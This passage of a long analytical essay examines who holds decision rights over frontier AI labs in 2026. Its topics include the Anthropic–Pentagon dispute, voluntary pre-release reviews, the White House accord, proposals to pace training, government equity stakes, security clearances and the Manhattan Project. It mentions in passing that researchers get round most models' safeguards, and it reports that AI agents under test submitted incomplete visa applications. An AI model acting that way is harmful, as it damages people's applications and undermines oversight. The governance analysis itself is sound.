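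The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Within hours OpenAI had its own agreement to put models on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes and said that the contract, together with existing law, protected much the same limits.

Anthropic sued on 9 March and had to go to two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, blocked Trump's instruction and one of the designations because she found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Anthropic could then sell to civilian agencies but not work on Pentagon contracts, and the litigation continued for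 months. The lawsuits concerned whether the government could punish Anthropic for refusing. They did not settle whether it could force a lab to change a model, because Trump never carried out the threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic that winter.

The dispute was about who sets the limits on what a customer does with a model, a decision right that falls under access. Anthropic kept that right but lost the Pentagon as a customer, and the Pentagon got acceptable terms from a rival. Competition between labs, which restrains a chief executive who turns customers away, therefore also weakened the one lab that had tried to restrain the customer.

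Inside Anthropic, Amodei seems to have gained the most power. He met Hegseth and announced the refusal in his own name, while the directors and the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust stayed in the background. A board can learn little in three days, and in Aghion and Tirole's model, urgency moves real authority towards whoever is already informed. But Amodei also depended on his staff. Many had chosen Anthropic for its safety commitments, and he could have expected resignations if he had given in.

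OpenAI's staff also had some influence, but only after Altman, the chief executive, had chosen the terms and announced the agreement late on a Friday. Employees and customers objected over the weekend. Within days he conceded that the deal had looked opportunistic, and he had its wording on surveillance tightened. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led the company's robotics hardware work, still resigned over the deal.

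The designation could have affected more of Anthropic's business than the contract did. Hegseth first announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon and Google are military contractors, and Anthropic trains its models on their chips. Had that ban taken effect, they would have had to choose between the Pentagon and one of their largest customers, and the government could have crippled the lab without changing its board. The formal designation was narrower, but the threat still gave suppliers and investors a reason to press Amodei to settle.

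*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by a former technical employee of a frontier lab who writes as jhallard, extends the dispute in a thought experiment. The government first demands and gets an existing model without restrictions, but competitors overtake that model within months. The government then gets the latest model, which refuses some military requests because of how Anthropic trained it, so officials demand a new version without the refusals. The government is then directing training, which nobody in Washington managed to do in 2026, rather than arguing about a customer's rights.

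In jhallard's story, the lab complies, but people stop working late and three or four senior researchers leave, probably starting with those who work on model safety. Investors get scared, the lab can't pay for the computing power it has ordered, and the government rescues it in exchange for board seats. By then the lab has fallen behind. If this is right, a lab's researchers have a kind of veto that officials can't remove by decree, because they need the researchers' knowledge and goodwill.

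Two things weaken the argument. The lab would collapse financially only if it constantly needed new money, and Anthropic's share sale has since raised enough for it to operate for a good while without more. The departures may also leave the chief executive and the government with less opposition than before. If the researchers who object most leave first, those who stay will be easier to manage, though the lab will be weaker.

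### Reviews before release

Until the summer of 2026, labs decided for themselves when to release a model. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (EY, *Trump administration executive action alert*, 2026). It asks labs to let the government examine their most advanced models for a month before release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). PPC Land reports that Trump put off signing that draft after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, an investor and his former AI adviser.

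Trump's order asks for voluntary cooperation, so it has much less legal force than the arrangement it replaced. President Biden had used the Defense Production Act to make companies report their safety tests, a requirement Trump abolished in 2025. The labs seemed content with the new order. Fortune (2026) quoted approving statements from Anthropic and OpenAI and reported that Google was positive too. On the day Trump signed it, Anthropic let another 150 organisations use Mythos, the model it was withholding from the public, so at that point it was still deciding for itself who got access.

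The government soon used a much stronger power against Anthropic's Fable 5, responding to Amazon's warning about the model's safeguards with export controls, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends controlled technology abroad. US law also treats showing such technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. A lab with customers worldwide can't easily separate them by nationality, which is presumably why a measure aimed at foreigners could interrupt access so widely. Depending on how officials draft it, such a control could even apply to a lab's own foreign researchers.

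Researchers find ways around the safeguards of almost every model, and the suspension happened because industry and government had not agreed which of these weaknesses were serious enough to hold a model back. A person familiar with the events told Axios that an agreed severity scale might have avoided the export controls.

GPT-5.6 came soon afterwards, and OpenAI released it widely only after negotiating with the government. Altman called the process productive, while the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release. Both statements may be accurate, because no law required approval. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to Fable 5, so it had a strong reason to wait until officials were satisfied.

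The government thus had considerable real authority over a release but, by its own account, no formal authority. This makes its decisions hard to contest, because directors can't ask for the reasons behind a refusal that was never formally issued, and a court has no order to review.

Axios reports that the companies dealt with many agencies, which sometimes disagreed. The White House led the work on the voluntary framework. The Commerce Department administers export controls and contains the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose job is to test models. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Axios that the administration had sidelined both CAISI and the agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity. CAISI had an operating budget of $15 million, but the Institute for Progress, another think tank, estimated that CAISI needed $84 million a year.

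Officials with so little testing capacity have to rely on what others tell them. For Fable 5, the information came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, supplies it and develops competing models. This gave Amazon influence over the release that no published contract gives it. Within a few weeks of restricting one model, the same administration allowed the release of another without claiming to have approved it.

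By early August the arrangement was more regular. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that officials met Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August to go over a framework under which companies may submit a model up to 30 days before its public release. At Meta, the framework adds a second party to a release decision that Zuckerberg previously made alone.

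These reviews affected release but no earlier stage of development. A lab can use a finished model for research while officials examine it, or keep a model for internal use without submitting it for review. A longer review period might even widen the gap between the models staff can use and those available to the public.

Who gains power inside the lab depends on what officials ask for. If they want evidence that safeguards work, the people who test those safeguards become more valuable. Altman said on television that a company had to be confident in its safety claims or the world would become uncomfortable very fast. A head of safety can now tell product managers that they may lose weeks of sales if an evaluation is weak. The chief executive gains as well if officials will accept a conversation with him.

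### The White House Accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 deals with what happens inside the company more directly than the reviews do. Six executives signed it with Trump: Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip designer Nvidia. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended but did not sign.

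The text is one page long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its main terms:

- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems.
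- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditors, and sees to it that the company deals with what they find.

The accord gives no government official a role. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it creates no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. The companies are to agree on standards among themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as an instruction to press ahead and self-police.

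Even so, having the auditor report to the board could matter a great deal, because it would give directors a source of information other than the chief executive. OpenAI's directors were weak in 2023 partly because they knew so little. In the earlier made-up example, managers got their own proposal through 72% of the time when their superiors could inform themselves about 20% of decisions. If an auditor's reports raised that share to 50%, managers would get their proposal through 45% of the time, with no change in anyone's formal rights.

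Whether this happens depends on who hires the auditor, which the accord doesn't specify. In 2002, after the Enron scandal, American law required the board's audit committee, instead of the managers, to appoint and pay a listed company's financial auditor. An AI auditor will find it harder to bring the directors bad news if the chief executive chooses the auditor and can decline to hire it again.

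The committee's powers are also vague. Its members could read their duty to get problems fixed as a right to delay a release until then, but the accord doesn't explicitly grant one. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee already has an explicit right to halt a release, so the accord adds little there. At Anthropic, it gives the two outside directors on the safety and risk committee an argument for seeing the auditors' full reports. At Meta, the directors on such a committee would owe their seats to Zuckerberg, so they could not stop him, though they might tell him things he would otherwise not hear.

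Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can sue a company for ignoring it. Most of the signers were the executives the committees are supposed to oversee, so they agreed on their boards' behalf how closely those boards would watch them. They can presumably interpret the commitment as they like until a law or a regulator stops them.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump asked a task force, which he named the Super Intelligence Force, to work out what comes next. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. According to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Fortune, the other members include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who had represented the Pentagon in talks with Anthropic. The group reports to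 Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

The force coordinates federal AI policy and has 120 days, until the beginning of February 2027, to recommend how to oversee AI. It has no decision rights over any lab. According to MeriTalk, Clayton said on 17 October that the force was considering whether to require companies to report incidents. He gave the example of 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's AI agents had submitted to the State Department during tests. He said the government had immediately told Anthropic to help those affected and prevent it from happening again.

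Executives now mostly decide when outsiders learn that something has gone wrong, and compulsory reporting would take that decision away from them. It would also help directors, because a chief executive who has to tell a federal agency about an incident within days would find it hard to keep it from the board for months. Directors would lose that benefit if the reports stayed secret and went only between the chief executive's office and the intelligence services, and Clayton's position makes that a real possibility.

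### Amodei's call for a power to block training

Amodei has proposed giving the government more power over labs, including his own, than Trump's administration has asked for. In June he argued that the order should have made testing for the most serious risks mandatory (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*). In October Anthropic told California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that the state should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*).

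The fullest version of the proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), came out on 30 November. It sets out five principles for federal legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and a general limit on how fast frontier AI advances. Amodei still thinks a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first.

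Three of the principles would change decision rights that no government in this account has yet changed. The risk assessments would cover training and use inside the company, as well as release. A lab would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to develop the next one. Regulators could block the training or deployment of a model that passed certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

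The waiting period matters because outsiders see less of decisions about internal use than of any others. Anthropic is trying out a voluntary wait of 14 days, while Amodei wants the law to require one four to six times as long. Anthropic has also postponed the first phase of training its next model from November to January. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Amodei calling that delay very substantial, because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

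The veto Amodei proposes would apply to his competitors as well as to him, so he would no longer have to choose between caution and keeping up with them. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios article, quotes his reason: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." The same article says many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. The proposal therefore also moves Amodei closer to his own staff's position.

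An agency's power depends on whether it can block a model alone, as in the federal proposal, or has to persuade a court, as in the letter to Newsom. In the earlier example, any two of the chief executive, board and staff could decide. If an official can stop the lab only when a judge agrees, the lab can go ahead when at least two of those three want to and the official and the judge do not both object. Twelve groups of supporters meet this condition. The chief executive, board and staff are each indispensable in six of them, and the official and the judge in four each.

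| Who can block the lab | Official's share | Largest share of any party | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official alone | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| An official and a judge together | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

Power is more dispersed when a court has to agree, whether measured by the largest share or the sum of squares. But court approval takes time, and a lab could finish a training run before the judge had read the court filings, unless the law stopped the run in the meantime.

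A legal power to block training would still depend on good information. Amodei proposes evaluators who work inside the company with much the same access as employees. They would see offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and could publish their findings subject to limited confidentiality, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting such evaluators, but the labs have not given them everything an employee would get, partly to protect trade secrets, according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

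thezvi also doubts that written risk assessments would restrain a lab that wanted to get round them. He says that Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and keeps another that it treats as the real one. This is a fair worry, though it counts most against a system that relies on documents alone. An evaluator who works alongside the researchers has a better chance of noticing that the company does something different from what it filed.

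Others object to the whole approach. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture" because large labs can afford the fixed costs and small developers can't. Regulatory capture means that rules suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. If he is right, the rules could spread power within each lab while leaving fewer labs. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues from the opposite side that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants a pause now and then an international agreement.

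None of this had become law by early December. CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), an Associated Press report of 4 December, describes bills that would require continuous independent evaluation, incident reports or a working way to shut a system down. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but lawmakers have not agreed on which ideas to adopt or on whether federal rules should override state rules. Trump opposes anything that might hold the industry back.

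### What the negotiator gains

In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described international diplomacy as a two-level game. A national leader bargains with foreigners at one table and with legislators and supporters at another, and is the only person at both. A lab's chief executive is in a similar position when he deals with the government, because he tells his directors what officials would accept and tells officials what the lab could do. He can tell the board that the government insists on something, or tell officials that his researchers would refuse to accept it, and neither side can easily check.

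The second claim is sometimes true, and then the staff benefit too. Putnam noticed that a negotiator can get better terms when the people whose support he needs would reject worse ones. Amodei could refuse the Pentagon more credibly because his researchers might have left if he had agreed. A chief executive therefore has a reason to keep some independent-minded staff if he wants to resist the government, and a reason to let them go if he wants to please it.

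A hostile government could also weaken a chief executive. If officials signal that a lab's troubles would end under someone else, directors who want contracts or quick approvals may start looking for a successor. The government would then have some influence over who runs the lab without any formal right to choose. This could happen at OpenAI or Anthropic, where directors can dismiss the chief executive, but not at Meta or xAI. Such informal pressure gives leaders of labs where power is more divided a motive to get firmer control of their boards.

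No board did this in 2026, and on balance the year's events favoured the chief executives, who met the ministers, agreed the terms of releases and signed the accord. Safety staff gained too, but less securely, because their evidence mattered only as long as officials asked for it. Boards gained mainly a promise of better information. A law could strengthen directors and safety staff by requiring evaluators to report to the board and the regulator at the same time. A law that let the chief executive's office write the risk assessment and handle all the correspondence would mostly strengthen the chief executive.

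## Government shares, veto rights and board seats

The influence that officials get from contracts and reviews lasts only as long as a lab needs something from them. Shares can give a government lasting rights inside the company. A company can issue shares that carry any combination of four rights:

- Income: dividends, and a profit if the price rises. This gives the government no say, though it does give officials a reason to want the lab to prosper.
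- Votes: mainly on who becomes a director and on mergers. They matter only if they could change a result.
- Appointments: naming one or more directors, who see the board's papers and vote on its decisions.
- Vetoes: blocking certain listed decisions, such as moving the company abroad.

Two American stakes and one Chinese stake, none of them in an American lab, combine these rights in very different ways.

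### Intel: votes that belong to the board

In August 2025 the US Commerce Department agreed to take a stake of about 9.9% in the chip manufacturer Intel for $8.9 billion, which Intel could already expect to receive under earlier agreements. In its press release, Intel (2025) described the stake as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights.

According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the government must vote its shares for the board's nominees and proposals and against anything the board does not recommend. It may vote freely only on matters that would breach its agreement with Intel, make it harder for Intel to comply, or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government.

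This makes the directors harder to remove. If every shareholder votes, an investor who wants to replace them needs about 55.5% of the other shareholders' votes instead of just over 50%. Intel warned investors that the deal would reduce their influence. One objection, in a letter to the Commerce Department on the Senate Banking Committee's website, was that it would "empower and embolden the board".

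Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, also benefited from the deal. Trump had called for his resignation over past ties to China days before announcing the investment, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Trump said he had suggested the 10% stake to Tan, who agreed. Tan kept his job and gained a large shareholder that had to support his board.

The agreement also discourages Intel from giving up much of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, without the government needing a vote. If Intel's ownership of that business falls below 51% within five years, the government may buy another 240 million Intel shares at $20 each. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* values the government's existing stake at about $41 billion, more than four times what it paid, so a purchase at $20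 would now cost the other shareholders billions. A lab could face a similar penalty for letting its model weights leave the country, for example.

### US Steel: a veto on closing things

The government's golden share in US Steel carries no income at all. Trump obtained it in June 2025 as a condition for letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. It lets the government appoint one director and block a list of decisions, which Spotlight PA (2025), The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’* and a comment in the Harvard Law Review, *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, describe between them:

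- cutting the $11 billion that Nippon Steel promised to invest
- closing or idling existing plants before certain dates
- moving jobs to other countries
- changing the company's name, moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh or moving its legal home abroad
- buying competing American businesses
- some mergers and reorganisations

Any action on this list that the company takes without consent is legally void. While Trump is president, the charter requires consent from him or someone he designates, as The Deep Dive points out. The Commerce and Treasury departments take over only after he leaves office. In his *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (2025), Trump wrote that he personally held the share. He put a Commerce Department official in charge of the vetoes. The director he appointed, whom the charter calls "independent", is one of the department's lawyers and so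 works for the president.

The government soon used its new position. In September 2025 US Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, but then reversed the decision. The Harvard comment describes this as a veto. TTNews (2025) quotes the White House as saying it had intervened "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority". If the threat was enough, Trump stopped the plan without making a formal decision that anyone could challenge.

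A government that can veto a plant's closure can in effect keep it running. The same clause would be worrying in an AI lab. If a government had held a veto over idle data centres or cuts in promised investment, it might have been able to stop Anthropic from postponing its next training run. A golden share designed to protect American industry could easily contain such a clause, whereas one designed for safety would let the government block the start of training runs and the release of models.

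The Harvard comment defends golden shares because they let a company try to persuade officials not to use their veto in a particular case, whereas a traditional agreement sets fixed rules. It also notes that the government needs the company's consent to get a golden share. This gave US Steel little protection, because without an agreement Trump could have kept the takeover blocked.

The president could block the US Steel deal under a law on foreign takeovers, and courts can't review the president's finding that such a deal threatens national security. The government has no equivalent power over a lab that stays American-owned. To get it, the government would need either the lab's agreement, perhaps in return for a contract, or a new law. If a lab sought a controlling investor from abroad, officials would have much the same leverage as they had over US Steel.

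### ByteDance: one per cent and one director in three

In April 2021 three Chinese state bodies together took a 1% stake in Beijing ByteDance Technology, a subsidiary of TikTok's owner. The subsidiary held some of the licences for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and for the news service Toutiao, according to Yang and Goh (2021). KrASIA's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance* gives the price as 2 million yuan, or about $309,000. That price would value the whole subsidiary at about $31 million, which seems far too low, so the state was presumably not investing for the income.

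BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported that the state got the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. That director can decide a vote only when the other two disagree, but he hears their discussions either way. He does not sit on the board of the holding company, which also owns the overseas business.

Sayari, a firm that sells data on corporate ownership, claims that the Chinese state's small stakes in technology companies carry vetoes over content algorithms and senior appointments. That would make a 1% stake far more powerful than the US government's 9.9% stake in Intel, but a vendor's summary is weak evidence.

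| Stake | Income | Votes | Directors | Vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, about 9.9% | Yes | Must follow the board, with three exceptions | None | None |
| US Steel, golden share | None | Only to choose its own director | One | Closures, investment cuts, relocation and others |
| ByteDance subsidiary, 1% | 1% | 1% | One of three | Claimed by Sayari, unconfirmed |

### The stakes proposed for AI labs

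Sam Altman suggested that each leading AI company give 5% of its equity to a US sovereign fund, according to a Financial Times report that Moon (2026) summarised in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. A month earlier, Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) had described a plan for OpenAI to donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund", in which Anthropic was not taking part. Trump named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as possible targets on 5 June. Later that month he said that stakes would make the American people rich, as Hale (2026) reported in *'It would make 'em rich'*. In the autumn he still said only that he "might" take them. Bernie Sanders's 50% stock tax is by far the largest proposal.

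Altman and Trump were mainly talking about income. Sanders's proposal could change who controls some labs, but not all. Suppose a founder owns 13% of a company's shares and has ten votes per share, roughly Mark Zuckerberg's position at Meta, while everyone else has one vote per share. Suppose also that the company issues new one-vote shares to the government, and that the other shareholders all vote together, an assumption that favors them.

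| Government's stake | Founder's votes | Government's votes | Other shareholders' votes | Power shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0% | 40% | Founder 1 |
| 5% | 58% | 2% | 39% | Founder 1 |
| 50% | 41% | 32% | 27% | One third each |

With 5%, the government gets money but no power. With 50%, the founder loses his majority and any two of the three can outvote the third, so the sum of squared power shares falls from 1 to 0.33. If the government also promised to vote with the board, as it did at Intel, most of that effect would disappear, because the founder and the government would vote together with 73% of the votes as long as the directors he chose stayed loyal to him.

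OpenAI and Anthropic would change less. Even with half the ordinary shares, the government could not choose a director at OpenAI, and could choose one at Anthropic only if the founders couldn't agree. Congress could change that, but only by an explicit law. A large stake without special terms would therefore weaken today's most powerful lab leaders the most.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator with Anthropic, opposed the government taking stakes in the labs. He evidently thought officials could demand a say over how the military uses a model without owning the company. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also opposed the idea. He has argued for years that innovators shouldn't need the government's permission.

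Other critics worry about conflicts of interest. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that a government with shares is like a referee with a stake in one of the teams. If the government owned 5% of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, the officials who review both companies' models would have a financial reason to favour OpenAI. A stake in every lab would remove that bias but still give officials a reason to want all the labs to release models quickly.

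Trump said in November that he would have "loved" a stake in Nvidia but worried about accusations of insider trading. That worry is greater for a listed lab that lets officials examine its models a month before the public sees them.

### Security clearances and the board

Officials can also change who has power on a lab's board without owning shares, by classifying part of the lab's work. Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations contains the rules, which the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency enforces for the Pentagon.

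A company can hold classified information only if the government has cleared both the company and the individuals who will see it. Three of its managers always need clearances: the senior management official, who is usually the chief executive; the security officer; and the official responsible for detecting insider threats. In a corporation, the chair of the board normally needs one too. Only US citizens can get an ordinary clearance.

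Other directors can get clearances or accept exclusion. To exclude them, the board passes a resolution that names them and declares that they will not have access to classified information and can't affect how the company carries out classified work. They keep their seats and their votes on everything else.

This may matter little for an ordinary defence supplier, but in a lab it could undo much of what outside auditors are supposed to achieve. In the earlier example, managers got their own proposal through only 45% of the time once an auditor kept the directors informed. If 40% of the decisions become classified and the directors who might object are excluded from them, the figure rises to 63%.

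At Anthropic, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela would both need clearances, while the rules would let the company exclude every outside director from classified information. If it excluded one of the two members of the safety and risk committee, that member would know nothing about the lab's classified work. Officials could prevent this by requiring clearances for the outside directors, and a government that wanted the board to restrain the chief executive would presumably do so.

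How much this matters depends on what becomes secret. A lab can put its military work in a separate subsidiary, or sell through a company that already has clearances, as Anthropic did at first through Palantir. The rest of the board then can't see the work done for one customer. If the government classified the main model's training methods or weights, the excluded directors couldn't see the lab's most important decisions.

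### When the owners are foreign

Foreign investors complicate this further. Part 117 requires a contractor to report foreign shareholders with 5% or more of any class of its shares, along with foreign debts, revenue and directors. Officials then choose a remedy according to how much control the foreigners have:

- If a foreign investor can't choose a director, a board resolution that denies it access is usually enough.
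- If it has a board seat but not control, the company signs a security control agreement and adds at least one outside director whom the government has approved.
- If it controls the company, a special security agreement lets it keep some directors, but the approved outside directors must outnumber them. A committee of cleared directors and officers oversees the secret work.
- Under a proxy agreement, the foreign owner gives its votes to at least three US citizens whom the government has approved. They run the company's board independently. The owner keeps a say only over a few matters such as selling the company, merging it, pledging its shares, dissolving it or declaring bankruptcy.

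The outside directors and proxy holders are private citizens with no earlier ties to the company or its owner. Unlike the government lawyer on US Steel's board, they don't take orders from officials, though officials must approve them. The British arms manufacturer BAE Systems has run its large American subsidiary under a special security agreement for years.

OpenAI would probably need only the mildest remedy. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, owned about 11% of it at the end of 2025, but the Foundation chooses the directors. The same goes for foreign funds that own ordinary shares in Anthropic. Google DeepMind's difficulty would be its staff rather than its owners, since its head is British and much of the lab is in London.

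The stricter remedies would change a lab far more. Suppose a Gulf state's investment fund bought an American lab outright and could appoint all seven directors, giving it a power share of 1. Under a special security agreement, the board might then have two directors from the fund, three approved outsiders and two executives. If the fund's directors vote as one bloc, the executives as another and the outsiders independently, the fund's share drops to 0.29. The two executives, whom the fund could previously dismiss at will, together also have 0.29, and each outsider has 0.14.

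Under a proxy agreement, the fund would have no power over ordinary business. The US government designed these rules to protect secrets, but they also free managers from their owner's control. Whether managers answer to anyone else depends on how well the outside proxy holders understand the lab. Retired generals, for example, might protect secrets well but be unable to judge a training run. The government approves the proxy holders, so it can influence how much expertise they have.

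### Bostrom's alternative: private owners everywhere

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks governments should spread ownership of AI companies among investors around the world instead of taking the companies over. His paper *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) describes a listed company, most likely American, whose shares people, funds and governments everywhere can buy, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. The host government keeps the power to set safety rules, forbid a product or halt development. In return, it promises not to seize the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares.

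His main argument about power is that such a company creates a "dual veto". A dangerous project would need the consent of both the company and the government, whereas a state-owned project needs only the government's. He also expects investors, including politicians and wealthy people, to defend the arrangement because they would lose money if the government seized the lab. He thinks foreign powers with a share in the profits might feel less need to race against the lab.

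Bostrom also claims that wide shareholding would be fairer than an American state project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90–0.92 for share ownership worldwide and 0.96 for a project in which every American has an equal say and nobody else has any.

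That comparison favors his model because it assumes that a lab's shares would be spread as widely as shares in general, while founders and early investors own large parts of the real labs. It is also more about who gets the money than who decides. In Bostrom's illustration, ordinary shares carry one vote and special shares carry 1,000, and he suggests that founders and other key parties might get the special ones. If founders held 1% of the company in special shares and the public held the rest in ordinary ones, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom says that votes should ideally be widely spread too, but his model doesn't require it.

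The dual veto has the same weakness. If one founder runs the company, the project needs only the founder's and the government's consent, and the sum of squares is 0.50, as in the earlier table. If it instead needs the consent of the government and any two of the chief executive, board and staff, the sum is 0.28. Both figures are lower than the 1 for a state project under a single official, so Bostrom is right that a private company under government rules can divide power better than outright state ownership. How much better depends on the company's charter, which he says little about.

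Critics object that the model would reward founders and early investors for starting a dangerous race, and that it gives people influence because they are rich. Bostrom replies to the second objection that poor people outside America would have even less say in the realistic alternative, an American state project, and that charities or governments could buy shares on their behalf. The first objection is harder to answer, although governments could still tax very large gains heavily without breaking the promise not to confiscate them.

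It is more doubtful whether investors could rely on the government's promises. Intel warned its shareholders that the Commerce Department could change their agreement unilaterally to comply with new federal laws, that the agreement bound no other agency, and that Intel might not be able to enforce a contract against the government. Bostrom proposes stronger protection. A lab could put data centres in several countries, or a group of countries could hold cryptographic keys that keep American data centres running, so that enough of them acting together could shut the data centres down. The Pentagon seems unlikely to accept that for a system it depends on. Part 117 is also meant to remove the kind of foreign influence that Bostrom wants to introduce. A lab that did secret work could sell shares to foreign governments, but it couldn't let them use their votes freely.

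Bostrom accepts that ordinary regulation may be too slow if AI improves very quickly. In that case, he suggests regular meetings with a government task force, officials inside the company, an oversight board or even a public-private partnership. The last three come close to co-running the lab. They would differ from state ownership mainly in that private investors would keep their shares, which would give them a reason to object if officials and the chief executive started deciding everything between themselves.

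## The Manhattan Project: who decided when the army, universities and companies worked together

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945, had no private investors of the kind Bostrom relies on. The US government paid for it, owned the plants and was the only customer. But universities and companies did most of the work, and most of the senior scientists remained civilians. Their influence depended less on their place in the hierarchy than on how badly the army needed them at the time.

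### From the president to the laboratory

President Franklin Roosevelt set up a committee to study uranium in October 1939, after Albert Einstein wrote to him, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010). Two years later he limited policymaking to five people, later known as the Top Policy Group: Vice President Henry Wallace; the secretary of war, Henry Stimson; the army's chief of staff, George Marshall; and two science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant. Bush ran the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the civilian agency for wartime research, and Conant was the president of Harvard.

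Bush, a civilian, said in December 1941 that the army should take over once full-scale construction began, as Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* records. The first officer in charge put off buying a site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted to buy immediately, and nobody had the job of settling such disagreements, according to the Department of Energy's *Groves and the MED*. In September 1942 the army gave the project to Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon. Within two days he had moved to obtain the site. Bush had not picked Groves. He sought reassurance about him from the under secretary of war and two generals, according to a history from the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge.

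Bush's remedy for the lack of coordination was a Military Policy Committee, placed between Groves and the Top Policy Group. *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (Bush, 1942) lists its members as Bush (chairman, with Conant as his alternate), an admiral, a general, and Groves, who had executive charge. The committee was responsible for developing and manufacturing the bomb and for planning its use.

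Bush hoped this would give scientists better access to decisions. In November 1942 the committee cancelled one method of making bomb material and sent three others straight to full-scale construction without pilot plants. Groves and Conant, a science administrator, both sat on the committee. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that the committee acted on their recommendation, and that the scientists' own executive committee approved the decision two days later, when it was already settled.

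Groves's superiors could overrule him and occasionally did. In 1945 he wanted Kyoto on the list of targets. Stimson, who had visited the city in the 1920s and knew what it meant to the Japanese, removed it, and President Truman backed him. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Stimson was an informed superior on that question, but he would have had little basis for questioning Groves's choice between two ways of separating uranium.

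| Who | Main decisions | Who could overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| The president | Whether to build and use the bomb, money, relations with Britain | Congress, by refusing money, if it had known |
| Top Policy Group | Broad policy | The president |
| Military Policy Committee | Production methods, plans for use | The Top Policy Group and the president |
| Groves | Sites, contracts, security, contact between laboratories | The Military Policy Committee and Stimson |
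| J. Robert Oppenheimer, director of Los Alamos | The laboratory's research, organisation and internal exchange of information | Groves |
| Du Pont | Engineering and operation of the plutonium plants | Groves, though the company could have declined the work |
| University of California | Payroll, purchasing and contracts for Los Alamos | Groves's contracting officer |

The president had a power share of 1 on paper, the same as Zuckerberg at Meta. Unlike Zuckerberg, the president was answerable to voters, but they knew nothing about the project.

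### What the contractors could refuse

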